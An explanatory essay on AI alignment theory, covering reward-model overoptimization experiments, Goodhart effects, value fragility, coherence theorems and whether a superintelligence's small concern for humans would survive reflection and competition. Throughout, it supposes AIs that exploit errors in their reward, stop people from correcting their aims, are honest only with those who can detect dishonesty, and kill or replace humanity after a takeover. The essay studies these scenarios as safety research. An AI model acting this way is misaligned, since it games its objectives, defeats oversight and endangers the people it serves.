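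Kwa and colleagues show that this fails if the error is heavy-tailed. A model can then have an average score as high as you like and a KL as low as you like, with no more real value than the original. It behaves like the original almost all the time but very occasionally does something with an enormous score. Suppose the original model has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing something that scores a million. Raising that chance to one in a million adds about 1 to the average score, while the KL is only about 0.00003. If the scores were normally distributed, giving a score of a million the same one in a million chance would need a KL of about half a million, so the penalty would prevent it.

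The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL, which could still produce real value. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks that score an AI's answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for high-scoring text and found nothing extreme enough to exploit. If a chatbot produced the best string from this search 1 per cent of the time, its KL would rise by about 13 and its average score by only two or three hundredths of a point.

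That is mildly reassuring about these reward models. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. A superintelligence choosing among physical futures would also have options that no one has scored.

### An aim that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more structured error, in which the AI's aim includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In their model, people always want more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the AI can increase one only by reducing another. The AI pursues its aim as far as it can.

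Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system maximizes only the sum of revenue and quality. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. Total utility starts at 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and quality at first raises it, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

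Under the general theorem, any AI that fully optimises the incomplete aim eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every method of optimisation, provided that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The condition is met, for instance, if the attributes contribute to utility separately, extra units of each add less and less utility relative to the resources they take, and those resources don't shrink towards zero.

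Dropping an assumption can remove the disaster:

| Changed assumption | What happens |
|---|---|
| The omitted attribute uses nothing the AI wants | The AI gains nothing by reducing it |
| The omitted attribute has a floor that people can live with | People may lose a lot, but the loss has a limit |
| People always accept one attribute in exchange for another at a constant rate that matches the resource cost | The AI can shift resources without reducing total utility |
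| The AI must keep omitted attributes as they were | With a suitable proxy, every gain by the AI's aim is also a gain for people |
| People can keep correcting the aim | They can obtain steady gains if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly |

The first change is unlikely to apply after a takeover, because people need sunlight and matter that the AI could use. A lower limit that keeps people alive also seems unlikely, since nothing in physics prevents the number of living people from falling to zero. And few people would trade their lives for more of something else at a constant rate.

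An AI that had to leave unchanged the attributes its aim leaves out would resemble one that respects the boundaries of existing creatures. It wouldn't need a complete list of human values, but it would need to know what counts as leaving people alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think it is hard to keep the omitted attributes unchanged when they are numerous and unknown. People can correct the AI's aim only while it lets them, and a superintelligence with fixed values would stop them.

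The theorem also doesn't cover an aim that includes every attribute but gives some of them too little weight. In the recommendation example, suppose the system gives the first three attributes full weight and well-being a tenth of that. It then settles on about 5.8 of each of the three and 0.58 of well-being, which may be too little but isn't zero. A small concern for human survival would be a weight of this kind, so the theorem is a reason to worry only if that concern leaves out something essential to people. For example, an AI that valued human lives but not human freedom might keep everyone alive in cages.

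### Experiments on reward models

The best-known measurements of a Goodhart effect in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because studying the effect with real people would have required huge numbers of human judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and measured how the gold reward changed.

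They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL, the curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
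- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, α describes how quickly optimisation increases it at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

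Larger reward models gave better results, because β fell smoothly as their size increased. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't make the effect worse, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL. This is some evidence against the idea that a proxy automatically fails sooner when a more capable system optimizes it, but it comes from only two sizes of a GPT-3-era language model.

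Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data. The language model then writes answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Normally distributed, independent error couldn't explain the decline, since it would let the gold reward keep growing. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors of these reward models depend on quality, so that the most overrated answers also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that the reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors, which their own tests of other models did not detect.

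*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect reward often causes the same decline across a wide range of environments.

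Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. With up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developers allow. The reason is fairly simple. The best of N normally distributed options is better than average by an amount that grows like √(log N), and M comparisons can tell us about at most 2M options. Optimising harder than that means choosing among options about which people have given no information.

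Under this formula, someone with 300,000 comparisons would need 90 billion to raise the achievable gain by 41 per cent. An AI with fixed values has stopped learning from people, so its number of comparisons, M, stays the same while its power grows. However, the formula limits how much people can gain and doesn't show that they must lose. Aouad and colleagues' theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent, so judging one answer gives no information about answers nobody has compared. But human concepts are useful largely because they carry over to new cases.

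All these experiments measure text quality. They show that optimising a learned measure can backfire, and that better measures withstand more optimisation. But the gold reward is only a model of human judgement, and a drop in it is very different from human extinction. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating their results, since their systems were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately.

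### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless values inherited in detail from humans shaped it. He thought losing just one dimension of value could ruin everything. For example, people might spend eternity in machines that give them pleasant experiences without any contact with reality, or the universe might fill with successful beings that aren't conscious.

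Carlsmith notes Grace's objection that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. Each one removes a component of value completely, much as the theorem about omitted attributes requires. Yudkowsky also claimed more broadly that if you started randomly changing an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value it produced would fall rapidly. Small random changes to computer code often have this effect. But slightly changing a few of the numbers in a trained network usually has little effect on its behaviour, so we can't assume that an AI's concept of happiness is as fragile as code.

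Carlsmith says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. Two similar sets of values may agree across a small range of options, but a superintelligence searches a vastly larger range. If the agreement disappears there, the best outcome according to one set is no better than a random outcome according to the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement disappears. The agreement never disappears in the example with normal error.

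Carlsmith distinguishes value fragility from the claim that different agents end up with different values after reflection. Minds that start out quite different might all arrive at the same values, even if any small remaining difference would be disastrous. Or their values might always differ a little after reflection without this mattering much. An AI that begins with a slightly wrong concern for people is in serious danger of producing a worthless future only if the error survives reflection and is of a kind that matters.

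If the argument for fragility applied to every small difference, it would apply to differences between people too. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, agree with negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, one group might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. Carlsmith has friends who would accept life in an experience machine, and on Yudkowsky's view they would be almost as bad for the future as an AI that wants paperclips. Someone who followed the argument far enough would distrust everyone else, and eventually their own future self.

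Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, given such power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. He doesn't prove this, and human values may be unusually close to each other. Still, his view is a reason to doubt that small differences in values are always fatal. Anyone who thinks slightly wrong values would be fatal in an AI but not in another person has to explain what kind of difference matters.

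### A strong effect asserted, not shown

People sometimes treat Goodhart effects as a general law that makes greater power dangerous. In one online discussion, a participant expected that a friend who suddenly became ten times as intelligent would make the world worse. The participant argued that people's mistaken ideas about how to do good have little effect because people bungle a lot, but that a much more capable person with slightly wrong ideas would do more damage. As evidence, they cited dictators they considered well-intentioned, including Stalin and his collectivisation of farms.

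Another participant objected that this merely asserted that Goodhart problems are robust. If more intelligence makes a friend more dangerous, it seems that less should make them safer, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if people were already at the best level. The first participant accepted that humanity might be safer if everyone were less intelligent. The second participant also pointed out that we judge our friends by what we know about how humans work as well as by their behaviour, and that knowledge of an AI's training could give us similar evidence about its aims. They thought a well-intentioned superintelligence could make mistakes but would be unlikely to make an existentially catastrophic one.

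The objection is fair. The proofs of catastrophic effects assume heavy-tailed errors, missing attributes or an objective that captures too little of what people want, and none of them shows that training gives AIs aims with these properties. But the reply that a well-intentioned AI would probably avoid disaster also rests on an unproven assumption, that the AI's intentions are good. An AI whose final aim was a proxy for human welfare wouldn't regard the resulting disaster as a mistake.

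### How hard an AI would push a small concern

Extreme optimisation matters most when two sets of values are similar. Human values and a desire for paperclips diverge even under mild optimisation, because little that people want involves making enormous numbers of paperclips. Carlsmith worries that the paperclip example therefore makes fragility look more plausible than it is. He suggests thinking instead about an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, as developers commonly train AIs to be, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how much power such an AI would need before it behaved radically differently from one with the right concepts.

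Suppose an AI's concept of harm were wrong only about unusual cases, such as whether copying someone's mind harms the original person. The AI could leave eight billion people alive and still make choices about copying that many of them hated. An equally powerful AI that thought a painless death harms nobody could kill everyone. Both AIs might pass nearly every test in training, because developers rarely give an AI a realistic chance to kill anyone painlessly.

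A small concern may not involve extreme optimisation if it can be fully satisfied. In the table, with heavy-tailed error, people did best at a score of around 3. If a score of 3 satisfied the AI completely, and it then picked at random among the outcomes that reached that score, people would probably do fairly well, even though the aim would stop tracking their welfare by a score of 100.

But an AI with other uses for its resources would try to use as few as possible to satisfy the concern, rather than pick an outcome at random, and a superintelligence would search very thoroughly. If exploiting an error in the concern takes fewer resources than providing real welfare, it will find the error. This is how substitutes that needed fewer resources replaced people in the model with two aims. A satiable concern is therefore safest when exploiting its errors takes a lot of resources. An AI that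 wants these eight billion people to go on living has fewer shortcuts than one that only wants happy minds, though it might still keep them all asleep.

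## A mind that resolves its own conflicts: what happens to a minor concern

The AI with two aims already had a formula for combining them. A newly trained AI may instead have many conflicting drives, including a mild concern for people, and no settled way of choosing between them. If it later makes these drives consistent, its concern for people could survive, turn into something else or disappear.

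### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an AI can do one of three things with Earth. It can leave the planet as a habitat where people run their own lives, turn it into a museum with a few thousand people in it, or turn it into a factory. Three of its drives rank these options differently:

| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for people | habitat | museum | factory |
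| Liking for order | museum | factory | habitat |
| Production | factory | habitat | museum |

If the AI compares the options two at a time and goes with the majority of its drives, it prefers the habitat to the museum, the museum to the factory, and the factory to the habitat. Its preferences are circular, even though each drive ranks the options consistently.

An AI like this will give up resources for a series of swaps that leaves it with the plan it started with. Suppose it has a plan for the habitat and will give up a thousandth of its resources for any swap it prefers. Someone offers to swap the habitat for the factory, then the factory for the museum, then the museum for the habitat. The AI is back to its original plan, with 0.3 per cent fewer resources. After a thousand rounds of these three swaps, it has about 5 per cent of its resources left.

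Philosophers call this a money pump. An AI that foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first swap, so Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter test. The argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices it would face.

The AI has to drop one of its three preferences to get out of the circle. If it stops preferring the factory to the habitat, the habitat ranks first. If it stops preferring the habitat to the museum, the museum ranks first, and if it stops preferring the museum to the factory, the factory ranks first. All three repairs make the AI equally consistent, but only the first leaves people with a world of their own, and the threat of losing money gives the AI no reason to choose it over the other two.

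Some repairs don't remove the circle of preferences. In her counterarguments to the standard case for catastrophe, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong with its view of oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and the circle is as bad as before. Grace thinks such repairs are probably rarer than helpful ones, but she isn't sure.

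### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem about consistent preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
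- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix the same chance of Z into both.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

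EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an AI prefers the habitat to the museum and the museum to the factory. Suppose it is also indifferent between getting the museum for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the habitat and a 90 per cent chance of the factory. If we set the value of the factory at 0 and the habitat at 1, the value of the museum must be 0.1. But the theorem restricts only the form of an agent's values, not their content. An AI with the factory at 1 and the habitat at 0 also meets the four conditions, as does every AI in the two-aim model, including those that spared people.

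Coherence doesn't restrict behaviour much either, unless we limit what an agent can care about, as the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo have both argued. Without such a limit, an outcome could be an entire history of the world, including everything the agent does. If we give a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent acts as it actually does, and 0 to every other history, then any behaviour maximises expected utility, even a rock's.

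The idea has more force if the agent cares only about how things end up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers values over the state at some final time, in a world where the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. If an agent in this world steers towards the habitat when it could have had the factory, and from another starting point steers towards the factory when it could have had the habitat, it contradicts itself, because no strict ranking of final states fits both choices.

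However, the assumption that makes coherence informative is that the agent cares only about the final state. This also excludes motives about the agent's own actions, such as a rule against killing people on the way there. In one LessWrong exchange, a participant argued that real agents often have such motives. Many people won't lie even when they are sure it would help them and nobody would find out. Someone who wants to be rich but refuses to murder loses very little by refusing, and wouldn't get much richer by working out exactly how much money would make a murder worthwhile.

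The other participant accepted that agents can have firm rules of this kind. But they pointed out that we build agents because we know what we want better than we know how to get it, and that an agent that gets around new obstacles does so because it cares about the future. On this view, coherence arguments still apply wherever the rules leave the AI a free choice. That seems right, so a rule against killing could protect people from an otherwise ruthless AI, provided the rule covers everything that would kill them.

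### Options that an AI never ranks

AI safety researchers have often claimed more than von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. They say that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that very capable AIs would maximise expected utility, because they would avoid dominated strategies.

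Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited through a set of bets, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

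Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. An AI could have a similar gap between a plan that keeps people alive and a plan for a factory, so that making the factory slightly bigger wouldn't make the AI prefer the factory plan.

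A gap seems to expose the AI to a new money pump. Suppose it prefers an intact Earth to a damaged one, both with people on them, but has a gap between each of these and the factory. While it is still making plans, it might swap the intact Earth for the factory and then the factory for the damaged Earth, ending up with something worse than it had at the start.

Thornley's solution is for the AI never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An AI that had given up the intact Earth would then refuse the damaged one. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness, so they don't work on an AI with incomplete preferences.

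This offers people only limited reassurance, because a gap leaves the AI free to spare them or not, and the policy can make an arbitrary choice permanent. If the AI happened to pick the factory over the intact Earth, it would then have to refuse the damaged Earth too, even though it never preferred the factory to either.

One critic combined a money pump with the complete class theorem, called the result a coherence theorem, and concluded that the paper's title was false. The reply was that the money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, whereas the theorem requires transitive ones. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C has no cycle, yet its preferences aren't transitive. Another critic thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful AI without it. A further objection was that an agent with gaps and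 a memory of its choices might look from the outside just like one with complete preferences.

The most interesting kind of gap for a small concern comes from a veto. If the AI makes a change only when none of its drives ranks the result below the present situation, even a very faint concern for people would protect them, because it could block any plan to kill them. But the order of events matters, because if the factory already existed, the drive for production could also block its removal.

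A veto can also block an outcome that would satisfy every drive better. A rearranged Earth with the same people and more factories might be such an outcome, but to get there the AI might first have to move everyone into uncomfortable shelters. If it judged each step separately, it would refuse to begin. This gives it a reason to judge whole plans instead, and to accept losses on one drive for gains on another. The concern for people might then lose its veto, and its share would depend on the terms of those trade-offs. So a capable AI will probably stop giving up resources repeatedly for the same thing, but we can't infer from that alone what it will want afterwards.

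### What the AI would see as a flaw

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of their book's online supplement, that an AI smart enough to understand its own flaws would correct whatever it regarded as a flaw, and not necessarily in our favour, as some people hope. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder. When people resolve a conflict between spite and harmony, the wiser ones may tend towards harmony, but an AI might have no such conflict. It might instead have to reconcile a drive that inflames users' psychosis with one that makes it invent facts, and its other strange drives would determine how it did so.

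*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* uses human evolution to argue that an AI would judge its own drives by its existing preferences, not by its developers' intentions. Natural selection built humans to spread their genes, but when people found this out, they didn't try to become more devoted to spreading them, because they judged the matter by what they already cared about. People would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics.

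Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI resolving its own conflicts is more likely to lose small traces of human values than to strengthen them. Their example is curiosity, an impulse to investigate things that roughly substitutes for calculating what information is worth. An AI that could do the calculation, and didn't value the impulse for its own sake, might remove it. Humans do value curiosity for its own sake, but they might not have.

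A drive to help people could be removed in the same way if it was only a means of scoring well in training. But a small concern, as this report defines it, is a final aim, and a coherent AI has less obvious reason to remove one. Suppose the AI's satiable concern adds b to its score and uses a fraction c of its resources. If it deletes the concern, its future self will spend nothing on people. By its present aims, it gains c and loses b. It therefore deletes the concern only if c is greater than b, and in that case it wouldn't have spared people anyway. The ability to edit itself therefore adds almost no danger if the AI is already coherent.

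The danger to a minor concern arises as an AI becomes coherent. In the example of circular preferences among habitat, museum and factory, there was no single score for judging a repair, so the result could depend on which conflict the AI noticed first. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six, and who aren't sure they would have had it on another day. A concern that starts out weak has little influence over such accidents.

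A participant in the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares thought a minor concern would have enough influence to survive. The participant argued that an agent won't knowingly put itself through a process whose result horrifies it, so an AI that felt anything like kindness before it started improving itself would try to end up recognisably kind. This is a good reason to expect some protection, but only if the AI can foresee where its reflection will lead, the faint drive affects its decision to continue, and the AI regards the change as a loss. A gradual change might never feel like one.

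### From existing people to better ones

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made that last point in reply. He expects an AI's reflection to look horrifying to him, though he doesn't expect his own to feel horrifying from the inside. He already has this experience with people. Some effective altruists have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and they endorse a result he finds deeply disturbing.

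Habryka considers it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about what existing beings want. He doesn't expect this concern to survive reflection and much greater power. He suspects that he himself would eventually see no reason to favour existing beings over possible beings who seemed more worthy of consideration. An AI that cared about something human-like might similarly take some ideal human as its standard, and existing people might fall far short of it. If the AI had learned from text, its ideal could be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text, although he calls this example very speculative.

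Christiano, who had argued that people care about actual cows, thought this was an unusual moral view. People who hold it give possible creatures the same standing as existing ones, and wouldn't spare even a trillionth of their resources for the existing ones. He called the view impartial or utilitarian, and doubted that humans would eliminate 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures given enough time to think. Another participant could imagine giving up existing copies of himself to free resources for something better, but only because he would consent to it. He thought he would probably keep alive any humans who objected to dying.

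Habryka answered that impartiality wasn't his point. He compared Christiano to someone from a pre-modern society who can't believe that future civilisations will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Later people stopped using the concept of gods because it didn't describe the world well, not because they had become harsher towards them. He expects an AI to find that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" are confused concepts too.

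The comparison fails in one respect: people stopped serving the gods because they concluded that the gods didn't exist, but reflection won't lead an AI to conclude that humans don't exist. Even if it decided that "preference" is a muddled idea, it could still distinguish living humans from dead ones. Habryka's argument is a stronger reason to doubt that people would live as they wish than to doubt that they would survive, since living as they wish depends heavily on what the AI thinks a wish is.

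Another LessWrong commenter described in more detail how a concern could change. Niceness isn't a basic feature of reality, they argued, so an AI can take the concept apart and build something new from the pieces. Someone who loved their country's culture and suddenly gained the power to rewrite every detail of it would keep what they liked and change the rest, and the result might appal others who had loved the original. People who love animals might make all animals vegetarian or more obedient, or replace them with robots. Each change would suit the person who made it, but the actual animals could be gone by the end.

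The commenter thought that rules about actions would fail in the same way. An AI that had to be nice could redefine niceness to suit its other aims. Or it could bring about a world with no humans without doing anything that counted as mean, much as people wipe out animals as a side effect of other projects.

Most people wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them, even with unlimited power. The commenter accepted this but called it an unusual case. Someone else hoped an AI could learn to care in this way, by making another person's aims part of its own. The reply was that human friendship is a more complicated strategy for forming alliances. It includes judging how useful an ally is, and it can break down after a betrayal. An AI could be a better friend than that, but human friendship would then not be evidence that this better kind arises naturally.

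One participant in Habryka's discussion wondered where the pressure on concepts like niceness would come from. A nice person's niceness helps steer their thinking, including their thinking about what niceness is, and they don't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of niceness. If an AI's concern for people worked like this, the AI would resist changing it into something that left people out.

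An AI's concern for humans could attach to particular individuals or to whoever fits a description, and this strongly affects whether it would accept substitutes. Parents don't want to exchange their child for one who better fits their idea of a child, and an AI that cared about people in this way wouldn't want to replace them with improved humans. Training might more easily produce a concern based on a description, since a chatbot deals with a vast number of people and has lasting ties to few of them. Such a concern would still cover everyone alive today if the description were "whoever is alive now", but many substitutes could fit "friendly minds that write to me".

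### Wolves and dogs

Soares gave a historical example of substitution in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Humans once had useful relationships with wolves and cared about them a little. But they cared slightly more about something that wasn't quite a wolf, and over many generations they bred wolves into dogs. He expects an AI that cares about "kind of human-like things" to edit those things too, until they fit its other preferences.

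Wolves still exist, however. People bred some into dogs and left others in the wild, and where they exterminated wolves, they did so largely because wolves killed their livestock. An AI with plenty of room could also create the beings it preferred and keep the original humans. But it would keep them only if it valued them in their own right. If it just wanted creatures roughly like humans, the new ones would be enough, and it would have no reason to give the originals space.

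In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that pursues a strange form of curiosity without being conscious, and keeps a version of humanity that it has edited to be more palatable. They warn against treating alignment as a single scale, on which an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and will be correspondingly generous. They argue that people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of the outcome the AI most prefers among those it can reach. The introduction to the *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

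The remark about efficiency is true but doesn't settle the matter. If the AI aims to keep eight billion particular people alive, no substitute for them will achieve that aim. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that the AI is unlikely to care about humans at all and that any concern it does have will be for something slightly different.

Some people would welcome replacement by a better species. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they do care about other minds and consider it a tragedy that AIs won't fulfil such broad values. So in their view, the lives of the edited humans or their successors probably wouldn't make up for the loss.

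### When the values become fixed

The two-outcome claim concerns a superintelligence with fixed values, but it makes a large difference when they become fixed.

If the AI fixes its values before it reflects, a small concern for humans keeps the form that training gave it. Reflection can't remove the concern, but any mistakes in it also become permanent. Even if the AI never edits an aim, the aim's meaning can change as the AI learns more. For example, an AI that has always wanted people to go on living might discover how to copy a brain into a computer. It would then have to decide whether the copy is the same person, and its original aim might not settle that. One LessWrong commenter who had tried to design stable goals repeatedly ran into this problem of new observations changing what a goal refers to.

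If the AI fixes its values only after reflecting on them, whether it keeps a concern for humans depends on where that reflection leads. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that modifies itself for long enough will reach a reflective equilibrium, in which its core preferences hardly change any more. A concern for people that lasted until then would be as secure as any other aim. But they mostly don't expect one to last that long, even if it was present in a young AI.

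As a middle course, an AI could promise itself early on to leave Earth alone, then let its other values develop freely. One participant in the exchange with Habryka thought that many humans or aliens would also make trades or binding commitments before they had finished reflecting, so that preferences they later abandoned could still shape the future. The participant thought such commitments were probably unwise, but they would be good for anyone the AI happened to like before it reflected.

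An AI's values may also never become fixed. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about a paper on AIs that rewrite themselves, says the main difficulty is that the total risk of disaster stays low only if no self-modification adds a significant independent risk. Suppose each revision has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the concern for people. The concern then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand revisions and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each revision, the concern has a 98 per cent chance of surviving any number of revisions. A faint concern can therefore survive endless revision, but only if the AI's ability to preserve its aims improves fast enough.

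Today's AIs couldn't do this deliberately, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares said nobody knows whether AIs will learn to modify themselves before they start building new ones from scratch.

### Successors and rivals

An AI that builds a smarter successor might find that the successor doesn't share its aims and is powerful enough to ignore it, which is the same problem humans have with AI. The legal scholar Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that capable AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves, which would slow any drift of values from one generation to the next. But a rival might force an AI to take the risk anyway.

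Competition might also favour AIs without scruples. A LessWrong commenter, random developer, compares the safeguards on an AI to the body's defences against cancer. Any cell can gain by multiplying instead of cooperating. Many mechanisms prevent this, but they wear out, and an organism that lives long enough usually gets cancer. The commenter expects that, in at least some cases, an AI's safeguards would also hold for a while.

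How quickly competition erodes a concern depends on how much the concern costs. Suppose two AIs start with a kilogram of machinery each and grow by reinvesting what they have. One reinvests everything, and the other always spends a fraction c on people, so it grows more slowly by that fraction. Let the first AI grow to 10⁵³ kilograms, which is roughly the ordinary matter in the observable universe and takes about 176 doublings. By then the second AI has 10⁻⁵³ᶜ times as much:

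| Share spent on people | Size relative to the rival at the end |
|---|---:|
| A billionth | 99.99999 per cent |
| A thousandth | 89 per cent |
| A hundredth | 30 per cent |
| A tenth | 0.0005 per cent |

Competitors would far outgrow an AI that spent a tenth of its resources on kindness, but they would hardly outgrow one that spent a billionth, because the universe doesn't contain enough matter for such a small difference in growth to add up. This supports Christiano's view that selection scarcely acts against tiny amounts of kindness.

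A pause at the beginning is far more dangerous. If industry doubles every month, an AI that waits a month to protect Earth starts with half as much industry as its rival. The rival could use that advantage to win outright. In a close race, an AI could sincerely want people to live and still be unable to risk the delay.

AIs could also lose the concern by accident as they copy themselves. About 84 per cent of lineages would keep it if the chance of loss at each of the 176 doublings were one in a thousand, and 17 per cent would if the chance were one in a hundred. For people on Earth, though, what matters most is whether the AI that controls the solar system still cares about them, because lineages in distant galaxies would have little effect on them unless they came back.

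An AI with fixed values could check every copy against the original and repair errors. If rivals also made a credible agreement not to attack each other, none of them would lose its position by pausing to protect people. Together, these would remove most of the pressure against a small concern for humans, as long as the AIs still had that concern when they fixed their values and made the agreement.

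Competition doesn't always reward ruthlessness. One participant in the LessWrong exchange about rules saw no sign that people who care only about resources control much more than people who have other interests, such as golf. They also argued that agents who will do anything for their goals have trouble finding partners, so AIs may come under pressure to have visible scruples. Someone replied that an AI could just as easily learn to be honest only with those who can detect dishonesty. Such selective honesty would give people little protection after a takeover, since they could neither detect a breach nor punish it.

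In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Hanson (2025) thinks that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves too much, because it would also apply to human descendants. If training and selection make later values unpredictable, and unpredictable values lead powerful beings to kill weaker ones, then descendants whose culture has changed would be dangerous too, and we would have to prevent any large group of them from existing. He suspects that we can learn something from earlier selection about what a mind will want later. He also doubts that all our influence has to come early, since people might have a long period in which to respond to what AIs do and reward good behaviour.

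A commenter replied that good things survive because beings who value them deliberately create others who do. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will wreck it, but a competent engineer can still improve the design. This explains how human values could change without being lost. A small concern for humans could also survive this way, because an AI that already has one would deliberately preserve it.

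### An AI that doesn't act on its own judgement

The AI discussed so far always acts on its best judgement. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) suggests building one that often wouldn't act on its own judgement. It would be humble, taking seriously that others might be right; cautious, trying small steps and waiting; and multilateral, seeking the support of humans and other AIs before acting. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any student but still allows that a student could be right about a passage.

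Schwitzgebel objects to ways of thinking that have each person decide for the whole world. If anyone who thinks A is better than B should bring about A, a single dissenter can impose it on everybody else. If a hundred AIs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that humanity should be replaced, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. If they must all agree before any of them acts, one AI's mistake does no harm.

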